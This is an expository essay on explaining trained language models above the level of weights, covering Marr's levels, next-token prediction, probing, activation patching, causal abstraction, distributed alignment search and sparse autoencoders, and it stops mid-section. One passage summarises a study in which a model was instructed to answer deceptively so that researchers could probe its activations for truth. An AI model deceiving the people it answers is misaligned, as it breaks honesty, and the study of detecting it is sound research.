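# Explaining Trained Language Models Above the Level of Architecture and Next-Token Prediction

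## What does it mean to explain a language model at one level rather than another?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every piece of text that could come next. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these networks. The engineers who build one know its architecture and training procedure exactly, and anyone who has the weights (the billions of numbers learned in training) can recompute an output step by step. But nobody can tell from those numbers why the model got one sum right and the next one wrong, or how it will behave in a situation nobody has tried. To answer questions like these, researchers look for descriptions in units larger than weights.

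A level of explanation is a choice of which parts and relations to use when describing a system. Many AI researchers borrow their version of this idea from the neuroscientist David Marr's book *Vision* (1982). Marr gave the example of a gas in a bottle. Physicists explain the gas's behaviour by its temperature, pressure and density, without writing an equation for each particle, and then try to show that the large-scale and small-scale descriptions agree. We can similarly describe a language model as arithmetic on weights, as a collection of concepts that switch on and off, or as an assistant with a character. The evidence for any of these descriptions comes largely from measuring and altering what happens inside the network.

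### From text to probabilities

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) presents a way of picturing them that is now common in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally.

A transformer works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For each token it looks up an embedding, a long list of numbers that encodes which token it is. The embedding is the starting value of the residual stream: the running vector at each token position that every layer of the transformer reads from and adds to. A layer has two parts. Its attention heads move information between positions, so that the vector at "it" can pick up something about the noun that "it" refers to. Its multi-layer perceptron, or MLP, works on each position separately and, according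 to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), does most of the work of extracting features from the text. In the notation of *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025), slightly simplified, one layer changes the vector x at position i in two steps:

x_i ← x_i + Attention(x_1, …, x_i)

x_i ← x_i + MLP(x_i)

Because every step is an addition, the residual stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and everything that earlier layers have written. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) compares it to an addressable memory, in which one head can store information in part of the vector and a later head can fetch it. Activations are the numbers that the network computes at one place for one input. They change with every input, while the weights stay fixed once training ends. The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent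 Detour Through Language Models* (2026), for example, has 32 layers and a residual stream of 4,096 numbers per position.

After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into a score z for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

p(t) = exp(z_t) / Σ_s exp(z_s)

The model predicts the next token from the final position because each position can attend only to itself and earlier ones, so only the last has access to the whole input. A separate decoding rule then picks a token, either the most likely one or a random draw, and appends it to the text before the network runs again. Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, warns against confusing the distribution a model has learned with the samples a user sees. Bland output, for example, may come from a cautious decoding rule and a long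 system prompt rather than from the network.

Training begins with pre-training, in which the network processes a very large body of text, and at each position an algorithm compares the predicted probabilities with the token that came next. The loss at that position is −log p(actual token), and the algorithm adjusts the weights to lower the average loss. (Perplexity is the exponential of this average.) The result is a base model, which continues text of almost any kind and has no particular tendency to be helpful. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of requests with good responses, and then apply reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, a scoring procedure rates them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scores may reflect human preferences or a check on whether an answer is correct. Lin stresses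 that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a removable filter to a neutral model.

### Four tools for looking inside

A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read a property from a model's activations. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, give the example of a probe that receives the activations for "The cat meows for dinner" and outputs the part of speech of each word. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. A sufficiently powerful probe may also have learned the task on its own.

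The other tools intervene on the network, so they can support claims about causes. Ablation removes or neutralises a component to see what changes. For example, a researcher might set the output of one attention head to zero and check whether the model can still repeat a name from earlier in the text. Activation patching copies activations from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose a researcher copies some of the activations for "The Colosseum is in the city of" into a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of". If the answer changes from Paris to Rome, the patched location carries information about which city is meant. Some authors call this an interchange intervention. Steering adds a vector to activations to push behaviour in a chosen direction. For example, a researcher might add a vector associated with French so that the model answers an English question in French.

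### Marr's three levels

Marr introduced his levels with the cash register at a supermarket checkout. At the computational level, one explains what the machine does and why. It adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, and buying an item and then returning it should leave a total of zero. The total should not depend on the order of the goods, or on whether the shopper splits them into two piles and pays for each separately. Marr points out that these conditions define addition, so addition is the right computation.

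Explaining a system at the algorithmic level means describing how it computes. For a cash register, this requires a representation for the numbers and a procedure that works on it. The register may use decimal digits, adding the rightmost first and carrying when a sum exceeds nine. Explaining it at the implementation level means describing the physical device, such as its gears or transistors.

Knowing one of these levels does not settle the others. The theory of addition holds in any notation, but the notation affects what a reader can easily see. Thirty-seven is 37 in decimal and 100101 in binary, and powers of ten are easy to spot in decimal, while powers of two are easy to spot in binary. The same algorithm can also run in very different physical media. A child who adds from right to left may be following the same algorithm as the register, and two programmers built a computer from Tinkertoys,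 a children's construction set, that ran the standard unbeatable algorithm for tic-tac-toe. Inferring a higher level from a lower one is no easier. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, since the shape of a feather makes sense only to someone who knows some aerodynamics.

Marr called the levels "coupled, but only loosely". For example, hardware in which connections are easy to add suits algorithms that do many things at once. Different algorithms also tend to fail in different ways, so errors can reveal which one a system is running. Marr and his colleague Tomaso Poggio concluded from experiments on human vision that the brain does not use their first algorithm for depth perception, but they kept their account of the problem itself.

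Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, carry the scheme over to language models.

| Level | Cash register | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Computational: what problem, and why | Addition, because shoppers' expectations of a bill define it | Next-token prediction, and how far behaviour departs from an ideal solution |
| Algorithmic: what representation and procedure | Decimal digits, added from the right with carrying | Representations and processes that researchers infer from errors, similarity ratings and word associations |
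| Implementation: what carries it out | Gears, or wires and transistors | Artificial neurons, attention heads and circuits |

Their examples show how the work differs at each level. At the computational level, a researcher can ask GPT-4 for the probability of an event and of its opposite and check whether the two add up to one, which they systematically fail to do. At the algorithmic level, a researcher can collect a model's ratings of how similar pairs of musical tones are and work out what arrangement of tones would produce them. The arrangement is a helix, in which tones an octave apart lie close together, as they do for human listeners. At the implementation level, activation patching has helped to identify induction heads, which are attention heads that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in its input.

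Marr's levels fit language models imperfectly. Ku and colleagues concede that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation. Taken literally, a language model's physical form is the chips it runs on, but the same weights can run on different chips, and an artificial neuron is already a mathematical abstraction. *Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) draws the lines differently. For a network that learned to play Atari games, it puts the learning rule at the algorithmic level and the network architecture at the implementation level. Davies and Khakzar object that such an analysis describes training and leaves open what the trained network does. Without further interpretation, they argue, one can apply Marr's algorithmic level to a trained network only trivially, by calling its vectors the representation and its whole computation the algorithm.

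That objection seems right, and it points to the main difference between a language model and the cash register. An engineer chose the register's algorithm and can say what it is, whereas training produced the language model's algorithm without anyone choosing it. Researchers therefore have to discover that algorithm, and it may not divide neatly into steps a person could name.

### Does a model "just predict the next token"?

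Hamrick and Mohamed also show how arguments go wrong when people do not say which level they mean. Critics complained that the Atari network did not really know what a ball or a paddle was. This could be a complaint about the network's goal, which was to score points, not to learn about objects, or equally about the type of network. The two complaints call for different answers, so someone who confuses them will respond to a criticism that the critics did not make.

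"It just predicts the next token" has the same defect. It is true of the model's output, because every run of the network ends in a probability distribution over next tokens, even when, as Lin notes, surrounding software treats the resulting text as a command to search a database or operate a tool. It is also true of pre-training, and more informative there than critics of the phrase tend to acknowledge.

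McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, made the case for taking it seriously (autoregression is another name for next-token prediction). They began with the training task and worked out what errors it should cause. A language model must find the output that maximises P(output | input). By Bayes' rule that is the same as maximising

P(input | output) × P(output)

In a shift cipher, the writer replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further on in the alphabet. Only one message fits a given ciphertext, so the first factor should be enough to identify it. But a network estimates that factor imperfectly and leaves some probability on several candidates. The second factor, how ordinary the message is as text, then helps determine which one it chooses. McCoy and colleagues are arguing at Marr's computational level, about how any imperfect solver of this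 problem should behave. They do not claim that the network calculates the two factors separately.

To test this, they took 100 sentences from a news site, made a less probable set by substituting unlikely words of the same length, and made an improbable set by shuffling the words of the second. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 decoded the cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable one. Ku and colleagues report the same effect in counting. When GPT-4 had to count the letters in a list, it was right 97% of the time if the answer was 30 and 17% if the answer was 29, which people write less often.

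Accuracy was lower for rare tasks as well as for rare answers. Shifting each letter 13 places in the alphabet is a common way to hide spoilers on internet forums, while a shift of 12 is rare. Asked to decode a sentence written with a shift of 12, GPT-4 produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet" instead of "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". A program that moved letters back one at a time would make mistakes that looked like typing errors. The fluent but wrong sentence is therefore the kind of evidence about procedure that Marr had in mind.

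Those accuracies are now out of date. McCoy and colleagues asked for answers without step-by-step reasoning, and claimed only that some cases are harder for language models than others, not that models cannot do them. A year later they repeated part of the study on o1-preview, an OpenAI model optimised with reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the new model did much better on many of the tasks but still showed the pattern. Its accuracy on the shift cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The difference in accuracy between common and rare tasks had largely disappeared. For example, o1-preview formed acronyms from the second letters of words, the rarer task, about as accurately as from the first letters (99.9% against 100%), but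 used far more reasoning tokens to do it. On harder versions of some tasks, the difference in accuracy returned.

A small observation from early 2025 suggests how the effect can survive long reasoning. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) includes a test in which DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, had to decode a cipher whose correct answer was nonsense. R1 got it right, but its written reasoning contains repeated doubts about the answer because the result "does not make sense in English". The transcript thus shows the pull of P(output), which the model overcame only after a long and hesitant search. These models are old by the standards of late 2026, and their scores don't show what current systems can do. The more lasting result is that someone who knew only the training task could predict the direction of the errors.

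Language models with the same training task and form of output can use different procedures to get from input to output. Elhage and colleagues describe a transformer with no layers, which embeds a token and immediately unembeds it. It can at best approximate a table of which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". For that model, "it just predicts the next token from word statistics" is a complete account of the procedure. With one attention layer, a model can also use tokens from further back. With two, induction heads appear, and the model can pick up a pattern from text it has never seen before.

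The blogger Scott Alexander argues in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) that people who dismiss models as mere predictors are confusing levels of optimisation. Evolution shaped humans for survival and reproduction, yet a person solving an equation is not thinking about reproduction. He finds a closer parallel in predictive coding, the neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. If that theory is right, a prediction task shaped people too, but we don't conclude from this that people only predict.

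His best example is a task that is itself next-token prediction. Anthropic researchers studied how Claude determines where a line of text should break. They found that the network represents quantities such as the running character count as positions along helical curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares these quantities by rotating the curves. The description "it predicts the line-break token" is correct, but it would not have led anyone to expect the helices.

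Alexander has good reason to say that the training task does not determine the procedure. But the argument about levels does not support his further claim that the inside "probably looks like a world-model, the same as yours". Next-token prediction also produces the layerless transformer, which is a table of word pairs and has no model of the world. Only examining a large network can show whether it has one. The comparison with the brain also relies on predictive coding, a theory of human learning that may turn out to be wrong or incomplete, though the comparison with evolution does not depend on it.

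Reinforcement learning makes "next-token prediction" a less accurate description of training. Pre-training compares the model's predictions with the actual next token in a text. Reinforcement learning instead scores text the model generates and raises the probability of outputs that scored well. The network still outputs a probability distribution over tokens, but these probabilities no longer estimate how human writing would continue. They work more like a policy for choosing actions.

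How much post-training contributes became a practical question in November 2026, when OpenAI's chief scientist proposed that AI companies limit their models by pre-training loss. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that this loss measures only the pre-trained model and doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning. His figures, as relayed in The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), compare two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1. Both had a pre-training loss of about 0.904, but they scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* (2026), estimated that among open-weight reasoning models with equally good base models, capability still rose about half as fast over time as it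 did at the open-weight frontier as a whole (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). He doubts that the figure transfers well to the leading companies' private models.

Pachocki, who made the proposal, sees the balance differently. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he holds that the other methods in modern AI are mostly ways of harnessing an intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a lot of data. By his account, OpenAI's loss on a private body of code fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to about 0.76, the point at which its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. Ivanov's estimate is compatible with both views, since it attributes a large share of recent progress to each source. Explaining a current model by its training therefore requires mentioning both the text it was trained to predict and the scores it was trained to increase. McCoy and colleagues reached the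 same conclusion after their second study.

Between the weights and the finished conversation, researchers have proposed several further levels of description, and they sometimes try to put what they find there into ordinary sentences. One demanding standard for such a description is causal abstraction, under which a simple model of the network must correctly predict the effects of interventions on the real one. From the smallest parts to the largest, the main candidates are:

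- Features: patterns in activations, usually directions, that stand for something a person can name, such as a city or a programming language.
- Circuits: connected sets of components or features that together produce one behaviour.
- World models and beliefs: internal states that track how things are, or how the text presents them, and that affect many different answers.
- A shared workspace: a limited store of information that many processes in the network can draw on at once.
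- Personas: characters, with traits and aims, that a model can represent and write as.

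## When does a higher-level description count as true of the network?

Suppose a small network takes three numbers, a, b and c, and outputs their sum. A researcher says the network adds a and b first. This claim could mean several things, some of which need much more evidence than others.

| Claim | In the adding network | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Someone can read a + b off the activations at some location | A probe that predicts a + b on inputs outside its training set |
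| Used | The output depends on the value of a + b stored there | Interventions at that location that change the output, compared with control interventions elsewhere |
| Procedure | The network computes a + b and then adds c | Interventions on each part of the procedure, with the results that the procedure predicts |
| General | It does the same for inputs that nobody has tested | Correct predictions on new inputs, including new kinds of input |

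The claims get stronger further down the table. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that researchers often word their conclusions more strongly than their evidence supports.

### What a successful probe establishes

A property can be decodable from a network that doesn't use it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes an example small enough to work out by hand. The network takes three numbers, a, b and c, and has three internal units that hold a + b, a + b + c, and c. The output copies only the second unit. For the input (1, 2, 3), the units hold 3, 6 and 3, and the output is 6. A probe on the first unit reads a + b perfectly, but setting that unit to 100 would leave the output at 6, because the network adds all three numbers in one step without using the first unit's value.

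Larger networks also carry information that they don't use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that some of it may be left over from earlier processing. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT, an early transformer, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. At nearly every location they examined, their probes could identify how the object phrases of the two sentences were related. When they swapped activations between inputs, only a few of those locations affected the answer in the expected way. They had also subtracted each probe's accuracy on randomly assigned labels, to control for probes learning the task themselves. The discrepancy remained, and there is no reason the control should remove it, since it tests what the activations contain and not how the network uses them.

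A model's activations can contain information about the correct answer even when the model answers incorrectly. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on a language model's final layer identified the correct answer in 73.9% of the trials the model got wrong, compared with about 2% for guessing.

A failed probe is not conclusive either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines image models that count objects. In the middle layers, patching the activations at the objects' positions changed the model's count, although probes recovered little about the count from those activations. In the final layer, probes recovered the count well, but patching had no effect.

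In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively and studied a probe that reads truth from the model's activations. They broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned list. They then ranked the features by how closely each one aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 2 of the top 16 features appeared in both rankings.

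Removing features that ranked high on both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing the same number of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. The difference was smaller when the researchers ranked the features on half of the data and tested on the other half (12.2% against 8.5%). They had also chosen the shared features partly for their influence on the answer, so some difference was expected. The small effect of the probe-only features is more informative. Removing the shared features did not make the model honest. Among 800 statements, it changed 86 answers from true to false and only 4 from false to true, so these features seem to have been pushing the model towards the word "true".

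Joshi and colleagues explain why the correlation is not enough to show that activations affect a behaviour. Suppose activations at one layer predict whether a model will refuse a request. An earlier layer may encode another concept that separately affects both those activations and the refusal. Researchers can rule this out with an intervention. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, that layer affects refusal on the prompts tested. This result does not show that they have found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the same intervention would work against a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round the model's refusals). Many parts of a network can affect a behaviour, and researchers who know that one of them does may still know little about how they work together.

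### Causal abstraction

To test a claim about a whole procedure, researchers need a way to compare the procedure with the network. Causal abstraction provides one. It requires three things:

- A low-level model, L. This is the network itself, with its activations as variables.
- A high-level model, H. This is the hypothesis, written as a set of variables and rules for computing each one from others. For the adding network, the rules are S = a + b and output = S + c.
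- A map, τ (tau). This says which part of the network corresponds to each variable in H, and translates activations there into values of that variable.

The requirement is that intervening on the network and then translating gives the same result as translating first and then intervening on the hypothesis. In the notation of Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, slightly adapted:

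τ(L[I ← i](x)) = H[τ(I ← i)](τ(x))

Here x is an input, and I ← i means forcing the internal variables I to take the values i. If the equation holds for every input and every intervention that τ can translate, then H is a causal abstraction of L. H can leave out most of what happens in the network, but it must correctly predict the effects of changing anything it includes.

Researchers usually test this with interchange interventions, or activation patching, which copy activations from the network's run on one input, the source, into its run on another, the base. In the adding network, for example, the base might be (1, 2, 3) and the source (4, 5, 6), and the hypothesis might place S at a location P.

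1. Run the network on the source and record the activations at P. If the hypothesis is right, they encode 4 + 5 = 9.
2. Run the network on the base, but overwrite P with the recorded activations. Let the rest of the run continue as normal, and read off the output.
3. Do the same to the hypothesis. Its inputs are 1, 2 and 3, but S is now 9 instead of 3, so it predicts 9 + 3 = 12.
4. Compare the two. Without the swap, the network would output 6. With it, the network should output 12.

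This is more demanding than checking whether the output changes, because the hypothesis has to predict the new value. But one correct prediction is weak evidence. In this example, the network would also output 12 if P held b + c, since 1 + (5 + 6) = 12. Testing with a different source can distinguish the two possibilities.

| What the network takes from P | Output with source (4, 5, 6) | Output with source (4, 6, 9) |
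|---|---|---|
| a + b | 12 | 13 |
| b + c | 12 | 16 |
| a + c | 12 | 15 |
| a alone | 9 | 9 |
| a + b + c | 15 | 19 |
| Nothing | 6 | 6 |

The definition therefore requires agreement on every pair of inputs. If each number is a single digit, there are 1,000 possible inputs and a million ordered pairs, and a computer can check them all. The researcher would also have to find where the network stores c and test that location in the same way. Nobody can try every input to a language model, so researchers test a sample.

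The framework is broad. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) treats activation patching, steering and several other common techniques as special cases of it.

### What does a score of 0.85 mean?

Real networks almost never pass every test, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the fraction of swaps that come out as the hypothesis predicts. A score of 0.85 means that 85% of the swaps tried came out as predicted, not that the hypothesis has an 85% chance of being true or that the network follows the procedure 85% of the time.

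A score should be judged against what a useless hypothesis would get. In many tasks the output is either "true" or "false", and a swap often leaves the predicted answer unchanged. If that happens for 70% of the swaps, a location with no influence on the output would score 0.70. A hypothesis that scored 0.85 and passed all of those easy cases would have got only half of the remaining swaps right. Geiger and colleagues (2021) therefore give special attention to "impactful" pairs, for which the hypothesis predicts that the swap will change the answer.

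The score is also an estimate from a sample, so Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, recommends reporting it with a confidence interval. If a researcher fixes the number of swaps n in advance, the true average lies within √(ln(2/δ) / (2n)) of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 1,000 randomly chosen swaps and 95% confidence, the margin is about 0.04, so a measured score of 0.85 gives an interval of about 0.81 to 0.89. A margin of 0.01 would take more than 18,000 swaps. The formula doesn't apply if the researcher watches the results come in and stops when they look good, but Asiaee gives other methods for that case.

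Asiaee also points out that the average is always over a chosen set of inputs and interventions. If a hypothesis has many variables, swapping each one with a probability of 0.5 is a more severe test than swapping each with a probability of 0.1. The same network and hypothesis can score differently on the two tests, and neither score is more correct than the other.

Finally, an average score doesn't show which inputs the hypothesis fails on. A score of 0.85 could mean that the hypothesis holds for every swap among 92% of the inputs and fails whenever a swap involves any of the others (0.92 × 0.92 is about 0.85). The researcher would then have a good account of most inputs and could look for what is different about the rest. The same score could also mean that every input fails with 15% of its swap partners, in which case the account is slightly wrong for all inputs.

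### Distributed alignment search

Unlike the variable in the example so far, a variable often has no identifiable location, such as a particular group of neurons. Neural networks tend to spread a piece of information over many neurons, and each neuron helps store several pieces.

Geiger and colleagues (2023) illustrate the problem with a tiny network that computes "p and q". It represents true as 1 and false as 0, and its two internal units hold the two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, so each unit mixes both. The network outputs "true" when the units add up to more than 1.8. If the first unit stands for p, then replacing its value on the base input (false, true) with its value on the source input (true, true) should make the network output "true". Instead, the units hold 0.60 and 0.94, which add up to 1.54, and the network outputs "false". The hypothesis seems to fail. But if one rotates the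 pair of units back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is exactly p, the second is exactly q, and every swap works, so the hypothesized procedure was right and only the choice of axes was wrong.

Distributed alignment search (DAS) automatically searches for the right axes. It starts with a rotation R of the activations at some location and a set number of rotated coordinates to hold the variable. For each pair of inputs, it rotates the base and source activations, copies the chosen coordinates from source to base, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. It then measures how far the output is from the hypothesis's prediction and adjusts R by gradient descent (many small steps that each reduce the error). The network and the hypothesis stay fixed. A later version, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) applies to the language model Alpaca, also learns the number of coordinates.

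Geiger and colleagues tried DAS on a puzzle that psychologists use to study abstract reasoning. The solver sees two pairs of objects and decides whether the relation within each pair (same or different) is the same for both. The researchers trained a small network on this puzzle and tested the hypothesis that it first computes the relation within each pair and then compares the two results. DAS reached an accuracy of 1.00 in the first layer. When each variable had to occupy its own group of neurons, the best score was 0.73. A rival hypothesis, in which the network only stores the identity of the first object until the last step, scored about 0.5, which is chance.

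These scores come from the same swaps that DAS trained on, so the search may have found structure in the network or just fitted the data. Geiger and colleagues checked by running DAS on untrained networks with random weights, which solve the puzzle no better than chance. DAS could not raise the score when these networks were small, but it could when the internal layer was orders of magnitude larger than the input. A large network apparently contains enough random structure for the search to exploit, and language models have large layers. A high score therefore needs a test on new swaps and a comparison with a random network. Researchers have also begun to test such methods on networks whose procedure they know in advance.

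A second experiment shows that even a perfect score can mislead. Geiger and colleagues took a BERT model that could judge pairs of sentences differing in one word, such as "A man is talking to someone in a taxi" and the same sentence with "car". They hypothesized that the model had a variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "taxi" entails "car". DAS found this variable in the ninth layer with an accuracy of 1.00. They then searched inside that set of coordinates and found that it split almost perfectly (0.98) into separate parts for the two words. The model had stored "taxi" and "car" separately and had not yet computed whether one entails the other. The same search scored about 0.5 in the network that compared pairs of objects, so that network did store the result of the comparison without the objects themselves.

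A swap has the predicted effect as long as the location contains enough information for later layers to compute the variable, even if it does not store the variable itself. Passing this test is therefore not enough to show that a model represents something abstract, such as truth or intent, because a location that holds only the relevant words could also pass.

### Finding the inputs on which a hypothesis holds

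Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, developed a way to find where a hypothesis fails. They keep only the inputs that the model answers correctly, so that they don't mistake the model's errors for errors in the hypothesis. They then use DAS or a simpler method to choose a location for the variable, and try swaps between all pairs in a sample of inputs. They draw the results as a graph, in which each point is an input and a line joins two inputs if swapping in both directions gives the predicted result. An algorithm searches this graph for large groups with at least 98% of the possible lines. Lastly, they train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

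Their simplest case is a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, trained to evaluate "(p and q) or r". They deliberately began with a crude hypothesis, that a certain location in the seventh layer holds the final answer. It scored about 0.78. The graph split the inputs into those where "p and q" was false and those where it was true. When "p and q" is false, the final answer is r, so a location that holds only r appears to hold the answer. If p, q and r are each true half the time and independent of one another, such a location would pass 81% of the swaps. The hypothesis could therefore score around 0.8 even if the location held only r.

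Li and colleagues then made "p and q" a variable of its own and repeated the process, which separated p from q. They had now recovered the full procedure from a hypothesis that contained only the output. They could also rule out "(p or r) and (q or r)", which they could not have done by testing the model's answers, because that procedure gives the same answers as the recovered one on every input.

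The second case is closer to ordinary language. Li and colleagues gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten statements like "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who had filled a particular container. They hypothesized that the model finds the answer by the relevant statement's position in the list. Only 24% of the possible lines were present in the graph. The hypothesis held mostly when the relevant statement was among the first three or the last, and failed for those in between. Selecting new inputs by this rule gave 90% accuracy, and a classifier that used features from the model's activations got 98%. The hypothesis is therefore false as a general description of the model, but nearly right for statements at the ends of the list.

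This result is persuasive because the classifiers could identify suitable inputs in advance. It is easy to get a high score by choosing inputs after seeing which swaps succeeded.

The third case is less convincing. Li and colleagues used a version of DAS to look for the part of Llama-3.1-8B's activations that holds the language spoken in a given city. Only 14.3% of the swaps worked overall, but about 98% worked within two groups, English-speaking cities and Spanish-speaking cities. However, swaps between cities that share a language shouldn't change the answer, so they would also work at a location with no influence on the answer. The 98% is therefore not evidence that the location holds the language. Li and colleagues conclude that the location doesn't represent language in general, since swaps between languages mostly fail.

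The method also needs someone to supply a task and a first hypothesis. Li and colleagues have mostly tried it on hypotheses with a single variable, and they expect large groups to be harder to find when several variables interact.

### Does a true description also explain?

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, argue that causal abstraction captures what any computational explanation claims, whether it explains a neural network or human thought. On the view they adopt, explaining something means identifying what makes a difference to it and answering questions about what would have happened if things had been different. A computational explanation does this with the variables of an algorithm. On this view, saying that a brain or a network implements an algorithm means that interventions on the algorithm's variables have counterparts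 in the system with matching effects. This correspondence is causal abstraction, usually after translating the system's variables into new ones, as DAS does with a rotation. They acknowledge that some philosophers deny that computational explanations are causal.

The account also adopts three conditions for when part of a network represents a property: the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information in the task, and the part can get the property wrong. Probes provide evidence about the first condition, and interventions about the second. For the third, suppose a network that compares pairs of objects makes one mistake, because a pair that differs puts it into the state it normally enters for pairs that match. We would naturally say that the network misrepresented the pair as the same. But someone could write a more complicated algorithm that includes the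 mistake and fits the network perfectly, and under that description the network made no error. We can therefore speak of misrepresentation only if we sometimes prefer a simple description that fits slightly less well. If that preference is justified, the description with the highest interchange intervention accuracy is not always the best explanation.

The main problem with the account is that it counts too many things as implementing an algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe a circuit that computes the answer to the pairs puzzle from all four objects in a single step. It also computes whether the first pair matches, but never uses the result. If its variables are suitably relabelled, this circuit counts as implementing the two-stage procedure of checking whether each pair matches and then comparing the results, though most people would say it doesn't. The problem becomes extreme when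 there are no limits on the relabelling. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under mild assumptions, any network can then be mapped to any algorithm.

They respond by accepting the permissive definition of implementation but asking more of an explanation. If we cared only about one fixed set of inputs, they argue, it is hard to see what we could want beyond correct predictions about every intervention. But we nearly always want to know what a system will do with new inputs. If a child solves the puzzle with shapes and faces, and we say she does it by judging each pair and comparing the verdicts, we expect her to solve it with arrows too. If she fails, our explanation was wrong, or true only of shapes and faces. A contrived relabelling gives us no such expectation, because it may not cover how the system would handle an arrow.

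This seems the right standard, but passing the interchange test is then not enough to establish the "general" claim. The test shows only that a procedure fits the inputs used, and a powerful search such as DAS may find variables that exist only on those inputs. Some evidence suggests that this gap can be closed. Huang and colleagues, cited by Geiger, Harding and Icard, used rotations of this kind to locate an algorithm's variables in language models. Whether those variables were in place helped predict how well a model would do on altered versions of a task, such as judging whether a price lies between two others when the currency is Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

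## What do features and circuits explain, and what do they leave out?

Causal abstraction tests a hypothesis that someone has already written down. Writing one is easy for a network that adds three numbers, but few people could guess in advance how a language model chooses a rhyme. Researchers who study features and circuits start from the network instead. They break its activations into parts, try to name each part, and trace how the parts affect one another on a particular input. They then test the resulting diagram by intervening on the model.

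### Why researchers gave up on single neurons

Neurons, the internal units of a transformer's MLPs, are the obvious parts to start with. A neuron computes a number, its activation, from the residual stream at one position, then multiplies a fixed vector by that number and adds the result back to the stream. If each neuron stood for one concept, researchers could identify the concept by collecting the passages that activate the neuron most strongly.

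Early attempts to interpret individual neurons went badly. Many neurons seemed to be polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Neurons in language models seemed no easier to interpret. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), Nick Cammarata recalls two studies from 2023. In one, Anthropic researchers gave neurons in a small one-layer model interpretability scores out of 14, and the median neuron got 0 because the rater could form no hypothesis about it. The other, which Cammarata started at OpenAI, found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

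The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with three neurons. Neurons 1 and 2 firing together might mean "cat", 1 and 3 "chair", and 2 and 3 "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so pairing them adds no capacity, but 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs. If a text mentions both a cat and a chair, all three neurons fire, and bread seems to be present too. Because of this interference, the scheme works best when only a few of the possible concepts are present at once.

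In a real network, the combinations would be directions in the space of activations. A space with n dimensions can hold only n directions at right angles to one another, but it can hold many more that are almost at right angles, so a network could represent more than n concepts with only slight interference between them. Individual neurons would then be hard to interpret, and researchers would have to recover the directions to find the concepts.

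### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder tries to do this. From a vector of activations, x, it computes an activation f for each feature in its list, which is usually much longer than x, and then rebuilds x:

f = ReLU(Wx + b)

x̂ = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + … + f_m d_m + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which allows most features to be off. Each d_i is the direction that belongs to feature i. In the simplest version, training adjusts the directions, W, b and c to minimise

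‖x − x̂‖² + λ (f_1 + f_2 + … + f_m)

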